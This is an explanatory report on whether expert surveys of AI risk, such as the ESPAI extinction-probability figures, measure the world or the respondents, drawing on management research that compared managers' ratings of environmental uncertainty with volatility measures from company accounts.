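# Do Expert Surveys of AI Risk Measure the World or the Respondents?

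## What surveys of AI experts ask, and what it would mean for them to measure the world

Surveys of AI experts ask the people who build and study AI when machines will match human workers, how fast progress will go, and how good or bad the consequences will be. The best-known figure from these surveys comes from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in that round, and that the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of advanced AI, for which the questionnaire's example was human extinction, was 5%. At least half of the answers were 5% or lower, but 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

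The number may be evidence about AI, if people who know the technology have considered where it is heading and their answers reflect some of what they know. Or it may be evidence only of what 2,778 people believe, just as a poll on life after death can measure belief in it without helping to settle whether it exists.

The press took the number as evidence about AI. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in early January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. In debates over AI policy, people quote the figure as if it were a risk estimate, like an engineer's figure for the yearly chance that a dam will fail. Single researchers' numbers are used the same way. In September 2026, CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Whether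 such numbers deserve this use matters because anyone who decides how much to spend on prevention by multiplying the chance of a disaster by its cost will spend ten times as much at 5% as at 0.5%.

Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", though they count them as one part of the evidence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, from October 2025, Katja Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that many do. This reason holds even if the answers contain no information about AI, because the claim it refutes was about researchers. The second is that every AI policy already relies on somebody's guess, and the guesses of many well-informed people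 are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to decide. This reason requires the answers to track the world at least a little.

### What the surveys ask

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people who could be invited, and in ESPAI this list determines who counts as an expert. For the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and a journal. It found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%, and wrote to each person. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15% of those the team could reach replied. An expert here is a recent author at a leading venue, who knows AI research from the inside but may have no experience in forecasting. The 2024 round had 1,580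 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Some ESPAI questions ask for a probability. The headline 5% comes from one that asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The 5% is therefore the probability of an extremely bad impact if the technology arrives. A separate question, without this condition, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which this report calls an extinction-level outcome. The median answers to three slightly different wordings of this question were 5%, 10% and 5%.

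In other questions, respondents estimated when milestones would be reached. Half of them received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until a milestone would be that likely. The other half received fixed dates and gave a probability for each. Respondents also used a rating scale to judge how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. These ratings have no unit. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which.

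This report refers repeatedly to two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast of 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The gap is puzzling because an occupation looks like a set of tasks, so HLMI would seem to bring FAOL with it or very soon after.

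ESPAI randomly assigned which questions each respondent saw, so most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample. For instance, each person estimated dates for only four of 39 tasks, which still produced about 250 estimates per task. This design lets the survey include more questions while still taking each respondent about 15 minutes. It also gives different wordings of a question to groups that differ only by chance, which makes ESPAI an experiment as well as a poll. Before the survey went out, the team asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to learn how they interpreted the questions.

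The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is one point of comparison. Experts on AI and other dangers made forecasts and debated alongside 88 superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate short-term forecasts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

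The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025, which surveys the same experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this lets researchers track how individuals' beliefs change.

### Thermometers and people who feel cold

The terms for judging such instruments come from measurement theory. Suppose an office manager has no thermometer and asks thirty employees on a winter day to rate the cold from 0 to 10. If she asks again ten minutes later, with the heating unchanged, and gets the same ratings, the ratings have high reliability, which means that an instrument produces the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what people say it measures, in this case the temperature. To check validity, she needs a criterion, which is an independent measure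 to compare with the ratings. She hangs a thermometer on the wall and compares its readings with the ratings over a month.

Reliability does not guarantee validity. An employee who writes 8 every day of the year is perfectly reliable, but the ratings give no information about the temperature. Ratings can also track changes correctly while getting the level wrong. They might rise on every cold day and fall on every warm one but always be far too high, in which case they would show which of two days was colder but not whether the heating needs repair. People quote the 5% figure as a level, which is harder to get right than the direction of change.

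The thermometer measures the air at one spot on the wall, while people feel draughts, damp and their own clothes. When ratings and readings disagree, the employees may be poor judges of temperature, or they may be good judges of something the thermometer doesn't record. Researchers therefore also need to justify the criterion they check ratings against, which will matter a great deal in management research.

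A survey's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 to learn how their opinions were distributed (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*). The survey succeeds at that if respondents understood the questions and resemble the experts who did not reply. The same applies to surveys of preferences. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, from November 2026, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. No future event could show that result to be mistaken, because it is about what researchers want. ESPAI could likewise measure AI researchers' beliefs very well and still be a poor guide to what AI will do.

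### Four parts of an answer

A simple model helps to keep the possibilities apart. Take one respondent's answer to one version of a question and split it into four parts:

answer = W + D + F + N

W is the state of the world as the respondent's information shows it. D is the respondent's lasting disposition, a leaning towards high or low numbers that the person brings to every question of the kind. F is the effect of the wording, along with the format and the order of the questions. N is noise, whatever makes the same person write 5% on Tuesday and 10% on Thursday. (Probabilities cannot fall below zero or exceed one, so a statistician would add the parts up as logarithms of odds. The reasoning stays the same.)

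W and D affect the data differently. When W is large, answers change when the facts change, better-informed people answer more accurately, and people with the same information tend to agree. When D is large, the same individuals give consistently high or low estimates across survey rounds, even on largely unrelated questions, and groups that have all read the same evidence still disagree with each other.

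F is the easiest part to detect because respondents are randomly assigned to different versions of a question. Two random halves of a sample have, on average, the same information and the same dispositions, so any difference beyond chance between their answers comes from the version they received. For example, in 2023, respondents given fixed dates put the 50% point for HLMI twice as far into the future as respondents given fixed probabilities. N can be detected by asking the same person an identical question twice within a short time.

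Outside an experiment, the parts are mixed together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience a version of ESPAI's extinction question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Some of this gap may belong under D, since people who spend an evening hearing about existential risk are unlikely to be a random sample, but the Harvard paper lists other differences too. The organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered bands instead of a blank space, which belongs under F, and more than two years of rapid progress had passed, which belongs under W. The comparison shows that answers to similar questions can differ about tenfold between groups, but nobody can work out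 from these data how much each part contributed.

In the model, averaging many people's answers divides the noise by the square root of their number. If noise alone scattered individual answers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of the 2,704 answers to the headline question would be off by about 10/52, or 0.2 of a point, so noise is not a serious worry for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues rely on this when they say that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even though the individual predictions differ so much that most must be wrong. However, a larger sample does not reduce the wording effect, which is the same for everyone who saw the same version. Dispositions cancel only if the people who reply lean high and low in equal measure. W is the world as the respondents' information shows it, so if they have all read the same misleading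 papers, the average will include the resulting mistake. A mood shared by the whole field after a year of startling news will also bias the average, although it behaves like noise in one person's answers.

D raises a deeper difficulty. Researchers can measure how far apart two people's dispositions are without knowing anything about the world, but they need a criterion to establish where zero is and so which of the two is biased. In the office, the manager can see that the shivering employee and the one in shirtsleeves differ, but needs the thermometer to determine which is the better judge of the temperature.

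### Present conditions, near events and extinction

Whether a criterion exists depends on what the survey asks about, and the answer to the title question may differ accordingly.

Some questions concern present conditions. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much time AI saves them. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers could check these reports now by timing the tasks. Both groups may be right, since they do different work with different tools, in which case the gap reflects a difference in W rather than bias.

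Other questions concern events due within a few years, so the answers can be checked against what happens. The same survey found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. By then it will be possible to see who was right, though people will first have to settle what counts as Nobel-level. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, has already compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts underestimated progress and superforecasters underestimated it even more. ESPAI's long-range forecasts can also be checked in principle, but the results for 2047 or 2116 will come too late to help anyone who has to decide something today.

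Forecasts of extinction are harder to check, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened, and survival would barely favour one forecast over another. In the XPT, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Survival to 2100 was therefore 97% likely on the experts' forecast and 99.62% likely on the superforecasters', so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. ESPAI's headline question has no date, since it concerns impact "in the long run". People would be alive to observe severe disempowerment, but the question combines it with extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear which of the two outcomes respondents had in mind and warns that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead.

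Anyone who treats the 5% as a measurement has to argue indirectly, from how well the same people answer questions that can be checked. This argument makes the large assumption that whatever makes researchers right about the next few years of AI also helps them judge whether AI will end in catastrophe. The respondents know a lot about AI models and trends, which helps them forecast when AI will be able to build a payment website from scratch, one of ESPAI's 39 tasks. But forecasting extinction also requires predicting how governments, companies and armies will behave, and people who publish at machine-learning conferences have no obvious advantage there.

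## Validation studies in management: managers' ratings of uncertainty against measured volatility

Management researchers faced a similar problem half a century ago, but they could look up at least part of the answer. They wanted to know how uncertain a firm's environment was, and they usually asked its managers. A few then compared the managers' ratings with how much sales and earnings had actually varied, using published accounts and industry statistics.

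Researchers cared about uncertainty because of contingency theory, which holds that the best structure for a firm depends on its conditions. If customers and technology hardly change from year to year, fixed rules and a clear chain of command may serve a firm well. In a market that keeps shifting, lower-level staff need to be able to make decisions without waiting for head office. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch published a pioneering study of the theory in 1967. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Starbuck and Mezias, 1996), a review of research on managers' perceptions, reports that Lawrence and Lorsch found firms did better when their structure fitted their surroundings. In the most successful firms, departments differed from each other about as much as the parts of the environment they dealt with, and the firm coordinated them as closely as the work required.

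To test such a theory, a researcher needs to measure the surroundings and the structure separately. Lawrence and Lorsch had only managers' perceptions of both, as Starbuck and Mezias point out. Suppose that some managers tend to see everything as unsettled. They will rate their market as unpredictable and describe their own firm as loosely organised. These dispositions (D) would by themselves produce a correlation between uncertain surroundings and loose structures, even if all the markets were equally calm and all the firms equally strict.

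Some evidence supports this worry. In 1976, Payne and Pugh reviewed scores of studies in which people described the structure and culture of their own firms. According to Starbuck and Mezias, the answers correlated only weakly with objective measures, except for the size of the firm. Objective measures, which management papers often call archival, are figures obtained without asking for the respondent's opinion. People in the same firm disagreed so much that Payne and Pugh thought the average answer could not be interpreted, and those in higher positions generally took a more favourable view. If managers describe their own firm this badly, they may also describe the world outside it badly.

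*Structural Contingency Revisited* lists research from the 1950s and 1960s that supported the theory, including Lawrence and Lorsch's, and a series of later studies that did not consistently support it. Textbooks for managers still include guidelines based on the theory. The theory may be wrong, but a correct theory would also look wrong if researchers tested it with an invalid measure of uncertainty.

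### Two questionnaires

Lawrence and Lorsch's questionnaire was one of the two early measures of perceived environmental uncertainty, meaning how uncertain managers say their firm's surroundings are. They had identified three things that make surroundings hard to manage, which De Noble and Olsen (1986) summarise in *The Food Service Industry Environment* as unclear information, uncertainty about causes and effects, and the time it takes to get feedback on results. Managers rated research, production and marketing separately, since a firm may have a settled production process and a volatile market. A foreman learns within the hour whether a batch has come out right, while a research director may wait years to learn whether a project was worth starting, so the research director's surroundings count as more uncertain on the feedback part of the scale.

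Robert Duncan developed the other measure in 1972. *Perceived uncertainty as a moderator of work-related expectancies and goals* (Largen, 1980), a thesis on estate agents that adapted Duncan's scale, describes it. Duncan defined the environment as all the physical and social factors, including those inside the firm, that people in an organisation take directly into account when they make decisions. For each factor, managers used five-point scales to rate how far they lacked information and how far they were unable to tell what the organisation would lose from a wrong decision.

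The remaining component was the ability to assign probabilities. Managers stated, from 0 to 1, how sure they were that the factor would affect the success or failure of their unit's work, and then gave a range around that number to show their confidence in it. Duncan computed:

ability to assign probabilities = certainty of the effect × (1 − width of the range)

A manager who is 0.8 sure that suppliers' prices will matter, but says the figure could be from 0.6 to 0.9, scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Duncan added the three components to get a total score for perceived uncertainty.

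A manager's score on this scale depends partly on how they understood the instructions. A manager who reads the first number as a probability, and is quite certain that a factor will *not* matter, will write something like 0.1 with a very narrow range and score about 0.1. Under the formula, that score means the manager is nearly unable to assign probabilities, even though they have just assigned one with confidence.

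Duncan tried the scale on 22 decision units, which were work groups with a supervisor and defined duties, in three manufacturing firms and three research organisations. Change in the factors managers dealt with contributed more to their perceived uncertainty than the number and variety of those factors did. Duncan had also noticed that individuals differed significantly in how changeable they thought their surroundings were, but pooled their scores anyway. Starbuck and Mezias quote Duncan's remark that people with a high tolerance for ambiguity may perceive less uncertainty than others in the same situation. That remark is about D, and checking it requires a measure of the situation that doesn't come from the people in it, which Duncan did not collect.

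### Ratings against company accounts

Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey did, in a paper of 1973. They had tried to replicate Lawrence and Lorsch's study and had begun to doubt the scale. As Starbuck and Mezias report, they had ratings from 102 middle and top managers in 22 firms, spread over thirteen industries. From the firms' financial reports and from industry statistics they calculated how volatile sales, earnings and technology had been. They assumed that managers in more volatile surroundings would report more uncertainty, so the ratings and the indices should correlate. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one falls exactly as the other rises.)

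The correlations between managers' ratings of uncertainty and measured volatility ran from −0.29 to +0.07. If anything, managers in more volatile surroundings reported slightly less uncertainty. Tosi, Aldag and Storey blamed the questionnaire, which they called "not methodologically adequate".

The correlation of −0.29 is weak evidence of a negative relationship between managers' ratings and measured volatility. Managers in the same firm share the same accounts, so the 102 managers' ratings could be compared with volatility figures from only 22 firms. With 22 independent cases, chance typically moves a correlation by more than 0.2. If all 102 answers were independent, that figure would be about 0.10, and −0.29 would indicate a real negative relationship. Even with only 22 firms, a strong positive relationship would very likely have shown up.

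Lawrence and Lorsch published a short reply in the same journal later that year. In 1975, Kirk Downey, Don Hellriegel and John Slocum tried to improve on the test. They surveyed 51 division heads at one large conglomerate, so each respondent reported on a separate business but all worked for the same parent company. They calculated three kinds of volatility index and an index of market competitiveness. Starbuck and Mezias report that the correlations with the managers' perceptions ranged from −0.24 to +0.21. With 51 independent cases, a correlation typically varies by about 0.14 through chance, so these figures look much like scatter around zero. A true correlation of 0.5 would seldom have produced even 0.21. A true correlation of 0.3 could easily have produced 0.21, but would have been very unlikely to produce −0.24.

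Downey and colleagues also gave the same managers both Lawrence and Lorsch's questionnaire and Duncan's. Sund reports in the review *Perceptual Accuracy, Knowledge Calibration and Performance in the Context of Environmental Issues* that the two sets of results had little in common. This is the more damaging result because it doesn't depend on a volatility index.

If two scales each correlate with real uncertainty and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the scales should equal the product of their correlations with real uncertainty. Two fairly good scales, each correlating with real uncertainty at 0.7, should correlate with each other at about 0.5. The same managers filled in both scales, so any general tendency to answer "uncertain" should have pushed the correlation higher. Either at least one scale was a poor measure, or the scales measured different things that were both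 called uncertainty.

Downey and colleagues doubted both the questionnaires and their own objective measures, and they called their explanations "conjectures which need to be examined in future research".

Neil Snyder and William Glueck defended the objective measures in 1982. They calculated volatility by Tosi, Aldag and Storey's method and compared it with the judgement of stockbrokers' analysts, who follow an industry from outside. According to Sund, the correlation was high. But Borisov and Lueg (2012), in *Are you sure about what you mean by 'uncertainty'?*, list the same paper among those that found no relationship between archival and perceived uncertainty, and quote its phrase "biasing effect of individual differences". Both descriptions could be right if the volatility index agreed with the analysts but not with managers, and Snyder and Glueck attributed that disagreement to the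 managers.

Agreement with analysts' ratings supports the index less than it seems to. Analysts routinely read sales and earnings figures, which make up the index, so their ratings could match it closely even if neither captured what makes a business hard to run. The ratings are also perceptions, so Snyder and Glueck were in effect checking the index against the perceptions of a group other than managers.

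De Noble and Olsen accepted the index as validated and applied it to the food service industry. By this measure, food service was far more volatile than electronic computing equipment, the most volatile industry in Snyder and Glueck's sample. Yet in a survey of executives at leading food service chains, with 27 usable replies, 52% agreed that their customers were "stable and certain". Of those who answered about suppliers, 64% said the same of them. Only 28% said so of competitors. De Noble and Olsen concluded that the executives had a narrow and myopic view. Tosi, Aldag and Storey had seen the same kind of mismatch and blamed the questionnaire. Neither conclusion follows from the mismatch alone. For restaurants, an obvious alternative explanation is the way the index treats growth.

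### What a volatility index counts

The usual index is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a series of yearly figures divided by their average. Dividing by the average keeps big industries from looking volatile merely because their numbers are big. Take two industries with the following sales:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady industry | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
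| Erratic industry | 140 | 100 | 180 | 120 | 160 |

Both rows contain the same five numbers, so they have the same average (140), standard deviation (about 28) and coefficient of variation (28/140 = 0.20). But anyone in the steady industry could have predicted next year's sales by extending a straight line, while in the erratic one it would have been hard to guess even whether sales would rise or fall. Boyd, Dess and Rasheed made this point in 1993, according to Borisov and Lueg. Frances Milliken, who divided perceived uncertainty into three types, had already argued in 1987 that only unpredictable change should make managers uncertain. So a restaurant executive whose sales grow by the same amount every year is right to call the customers stable, even if the coefficient of variation is high.

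L. J. Bourgeois avoided the problem in 1985 by using first differences, the changes from each year to the next. In the steady industry these are 20, 20, 20 and 20, so their standard deviation is zero. In the erratic industry they are −40, +80, −60 and +40, with a standard deviation of about 57. A year earlier, Dess and Beard had proposed fitting a straight line to ten years of figures and measuring only the departures from it. The steady industry also scores zero on this measure.

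Removing trends from the volatility measures is right in principle, but it did not improve their correlation with managers' ratings when Borisov and Lueg tested it. This suggests that trends were not the main reason for the weak correlations. Borisov and Lueg surveyed the 110 largest listed German companies, 60 of which replied. Their questionnaire, by Danny Miller, had items such as whether "demand and consumer tastes are fairly easy to forecast". They calculated the volatility of six quantities, including sales, employment and total assets, with and without trends. Perceived uncertainty correlated with the six at 0.27 to 0.37 with trends left in and at 0.05 to 0.36 with trends removed, and the average was slightly lower after removal.

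These German correlations are clearly stronger than those of the 1970s but still modest. A correlation of 0.37 means the index accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ratings. Sund mentions a higher result, 0.40 to 0.59, from Keats and Hitt in 1988, but their "perceptions" came from two judges who read statements in companies' annual reports, which discuss the same sales figures that go into the index. *A Critical Review of the Environmental Uncertainty Literature Since 1987* (McIver, Shimizu and Kim, 2009) describes an experiment by Isabella and Waddock in which 225 bank officers played a bank simulation game. Officers who saw the environment as predictable also felt certain about it, but the environment's volatility was not associated with how uncertain they felt.

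Removing a straight trend doesn't make volatility a measure of unpredictability either. Sales that alternate between 100 and 180 every year have large first differences, but after a few years they would be easy to predict. McIver and colleagues suggest using the spread of security analysts' forecasts instead, because it shows how hard the future was to predict at the time. This is closer to the idea of uncertainty, but it loses the main advantage of an objective measure because forecasts are opinions.

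### Did accurate managers run better firms?

Bourgeois also compared perceptions with volatility because writers on strategy had told managers to base decisions on an accurate view of their surroundings, and nobody had tested whether those who did so earned more. The test also bears on validity, because if firms whose managers agree with the index perform better, the agreement is unlikely to be an accident, and both the ratings and the index probably contain some information about the world.

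Bourgeois gave a modified version of Duncan's questionnaire to 99 executives in 20 firms and compared their answers with volatility in industry statistics. Firms where perceived uncertainty matched measured volatility performed better economically. Bourgeois concluded that trying to avoid true uncertainty may harm a firm.

With 20 firms, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so a study this small can detect only large effects and tends to exaggerate them. Bourgeois also averaged the answers within each management team, which hides individual errors, as Starbuck and Mezias warn. The result may therefore hold for teams without showing that any particular executive saw the industry clearly. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a profitable firm can afford better market research.

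Donald McCabe repeated the test in *The Assessment of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty and Economic Performance* (Human Relations, 1990), with 84 people from 26 American companies that either made corrugated boxes or ran passenger airlines. Sund reports a marginally significant correlation between accuracy and performance in one industry and none in the other. Agreement among a firm's managers about the level of uncertainty was not associated with better performance either. McCabe suggested that accuracy and consensus may detract from performance in complex, unstable environments.

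Accuracy could hurt performance, because managers who see exactly how unpredictable their market is may hesitate while a confident rival with a less accurate picture acts. But if accuracy can help, harm or make no difference, performance is a poor test of whether the ratings are accurate. McCabe's result weakens the support that Bourgeois's study gave to the ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings are wrong.

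### Which side was at fault

Starbuck and Mezias searched a database of business research from 1986 to early 1994 and were astonished to find no study that compared managers' perceptions with objective measures, though they acknowledged that larger studies might include such comparisons. Managers' ratings remained in wide use, and the choice of measure could affect what researchers concluded. McIver and colleagues give an example from leadership research, in which one team measured uncertainty by questionnaire and found that charismatic chief executives made more difference to performance when uncertainty was high. Another team used an objective measure of volatility and found no such effect.

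Starbuck and Mezias name three possible sources of the low correlations: poor questionnaires, poor objective measures and inaccurate perceptions. Researchers could not tell from the early studies which of these was responsible. If errors are unrelated, the correlation between ratings and index is the product of two unknown numbers, the ratings' correlation with real uncertainty and the index's correlation with it. A result of 0.08 could therefore come from ratings that correlate at 0.8 with real uncertainty and an index that correlates at 0.1, or the reverse.

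A third measure can settle a disagreement between two others if its errors are independent of theirs. Duncan's scale might have done this for Lawrence and Lorsch's, but the scales didn't agree with each other or with the indices, so no measure could serve as a reference for the rest. The stockbrokers' analysts did agree with the index, which would have been strong evidence against the managers' ratings if the analysts had formed their views without looking at sales and earnings.

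## Why managers' perceptions and objective measures diverged, and what carries over to AI

Management researchers argued for decades about why managers' ratings and the volatility figures disagreed, with no third measure to settle the question. Some blamed noise in the scales. Others thought that the ratings and the figures measured different things, that the ratings mostly reflected the managers' temperaments, or that managers were wrong about their surroundings. A few held that perceptions drive what firms do and are therefore the right thing to measure, whether or not they match the volatility figures. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each has a counterpart in surveys of AI experts.

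### How much noise can explain

Managers may have perceived volatility fairly well while both measures were noisy. Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the index)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise, from 0 to 1. Suppose the true correlation between perceived and actual volatility is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.6 for the ratings and 0.7 for the index. The researcher will then observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.32, and will conclude that volatility accounts for about 10% of the variation in perceptions when it really accounts for 25%.

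Both reliabilities may well have been low. Sund notes that several researchers questioned the reliability of Duncan's scale. Company accounts contain errors too. Starbuck and Mezias cite a 1977 study that found a 30% error rate in the research spending recorded in Compustat, a widely used business research database. Borisov and Lueg found correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 among German companies, which are close to 0.32, so those managers may have perceived volatility better than the raw correlations suggest.

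The results of the 1970s are harder to explain by noise. Tosi, Aldag and Storey's highest correlation was 0.07. For a true correlation of 0.5 to shrink that far, the reliabilities of the two measures would have to multiply to about 0.02, for example 0.14 each, which would make both almost pure noise. Attenuation also never turns a positive correlation into a negative one. Chance can do that in a small sample, but in the two early studies the correlations were negative more often than positive.

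The formula assumes that errors are random, but Starbuck (2004), in *Methodological Challenges Posed by Measures of Performance*, doubts that people's errors are random. People tend to give answers that seem to fit together, so survey responses can be consistent with each other even if they have little relation to anything outside the survey.

In a large AI survey, noise hardly affects the average, but it still weakens correlations between people's answers to different questions. If researchers find only a weak correlation between expecting HLMI sooner and giving a higher probability of extinction, the reason may just be that answers people give once, in a few seconds, are noisy.

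### The same word for different things

Milliken (1987) suggested that some of the confusion arose because researchers used one word for three kinds of uncertainty. As McIver and colleagues summarise them, a manager has state uncertainty when they cannot predict how the firm's surroundings will change, effect uncertainty when they cannot predict how a change will affect the firm, and response uncertainty when they don't know how the firm could respond or what would result.

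A hypothetical ferry company has had steady ticket sales for twenty years when the government announces that it may build a bridge. The manager now faces state uncertainty, which ends when the government signs the contract. But the manager may still not know how many passengers will stay with the ferry, or whether to sell a ship now or wait. The company's volatility index stays close to zero throughout, even though the manager is right to feel very uncertain.

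Duncan's questionnaire covered roughly all three kinds and combined them in one total. An index of past sales tells us something about state uncertainty but very little about the other two kinds, so we shouldn't expect most of the total to track it. Researchers continued to use single scores. McIver and colleagues reviewed 77 empirical studies from 1988 to 2007, and 34 of them treated uncertainty as one-dimensional.

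Managers' ratings and the objective index may also describe different environments. In *Divergence Between Archival and Perceptual Measures of the Environment*, Boyd, Dess and Rasheed (1993) traced the divergence to two causes. One is the level of analysis, since the index usually describes a whole industry and the manager a particular market. The other is "mediating filters", which affect how managers perceive their environment. The difference in level can be large. When Starbuck and Mezias asked 70 managers what industry they worked in, only five could match their business to one of the government's four-digit industry codes, which American researchers nearly always use. Others described their market as "alkaline batteries" or "Jewish inground burial", and many competed only in one city or region, while the codes cover the whole country.

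Managers can also interpret the words on the scale differently, depending on what they are used to. Starbuck and Mezias imagine two managers who each know that their industry grew by 10%. The one whose industry usually grows by 3% calls this "dynamic", and the one used to 30% calls it "static". If every manager rates uncertainty against what is normal in their own industry, managers in stable and volatile industries will all circle the middle of the scale. A researcher who compares thirteen industries will then find no correlation between the ratings and the objective measures, even if each manager could state next year's likely range of sales exactly.

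There is direct evidence that respondents distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. In *Object and Relations Uncertainty*, Francolini had people compare statements about uncertainty. Without prompting, they separated statements about missing information on tangible things from those about social relationships. To resolve uncertainty about tangible things, they preferred to gather more information, while for relationships they preferred to change how they dealt with the other party.

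Doty, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2006), in *Divergence Between Informant and Archival Measures of the Environment*, tested the extent of such differences in meaning. They found that uncertainty about the environment and variation in the environment were distinct even when the same managers rated both, so a sales index had been used as a proxy for something managers themselves regard as separate from variation. But they concluded that these real differences did not rule out bias in managers' perceptions. In a passage quoted by Sund, they report "more and possibly stronger evidence" for perceptual error than for differences in meaning.

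### The manager's temperament

Downey and Slocum suggested in 1975, as Duncan did, that tolerance for ambiguity influences managers' ratings of uncertainty. Two years later, Downey, Hellriegel and Slocum examined whether the cognitive traits of 51 division managers explained differences in how uncertain they felt. If temperament is the main influence, the ratings measure the managers' personalities more than the conditions in their markets.

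One way to test whether ratings reflect the market or the executive is to check how closely colleagues agree. Executives in the same firm share a market, so they would give the same ratings if ratings depended only on the market. In *Firm and industry as determinants of executive perceptions of the environment*, Sutcliffe and Huber (1998) studied how top executives perceived five features of their business environment. Firm and industry together explained about 40% of the variance, a standard measure of how much answers differ.

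The other 60% of the variance is between executives in the same firm. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7, noise would make up 30% of the total variance, leaving 30% for lasting differences between colleagues. Some of those differences come from their jobs rather than their temperament, because a finance director and a head of production deal with different parts of the market. The 40% may also include shared mistakes, because executives in one firm read the same reports and have lunch together. It is better read as an upper limit on how much of the variation comes from real differences between firms' and industries' surroundings.

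Doty and colleagues examined the filters more closely. According to Sund, these included features of the organisation, such as how centralised and formal it was, and personal traits, such as tolerance for ambiguity and aversion to risk. The effect of personal traits on perceptions of how much the environment varied did not shrink when the researchers took the type of firm into account. This suggests that the traits didn't matter only because cautious people end up in bureaucratic firms.

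### Managers who were wrong

A questionnaire can be unclear and a temperament can colour a rating, but some questions have a plain numerical answer. In *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*, Mezias and Starbuck (2003) reported on two decades of work and two studies of what managers believe about their organisations and environments. Starbuck's slide *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions* gives the errors for one group, managers studying for an executive MBA:

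| Share of managers | Error |
|---|---|
| 35% | less than 11% |
| 35% | 75% to 100% too low |
| 24% | 200% to 4,800% too high |

Vague words such as "dynamic" cannot explain answers that are 4,800% too high, or 49 times the true figure. Looking back on both studies, Starbuck wrote that only three-eighths of managers had fairly accurate perceptions and that neither experience nor speciality made a difference, so a sales manager was no more likely than anyone else to be right about sales.

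If all these managers had answered the same question, the median answer would have been among the accurate ones, even though 59% of the managers were far off. The mean would have been too high, because an answer can be 4,800% too high but never more than 100% too low. Starbuck and Mezias cite older experiments in which the average was quite accurate although almost no individual was. A survey can therefore be useful even when most respondents are wrong, provided that their errors fall on both sides of the truth.

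The *British Journal of Management* published several replies, in which most critics accepted the errors but questioned their importance. Das (2003), in *Managerial Perceptions and the Essence of the Managerial World*, argued that the sources and practical consequences of the errors were more interesting than their size. Daniels (2003), in *Asking a straightforward question*, wanted research on what perceptions do for managers, including how they help, and on the role of emotions. Winter, as summarised by Sund, argued that only a small amount of information is strategically important. A manager who sells alkaline batteries in Ohio may have no reason to remember national sales figures.

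In *Re-appraising managers' perceptual errors*, Maule and Hodgkinson (2003) brought in research on calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A manager who knows their estimate is wrong will look up the figure before acting. The results from the very large firm in Starbuck's slide are somewhat reassuring, because 40% to 80% of the people there answered "I don't know".

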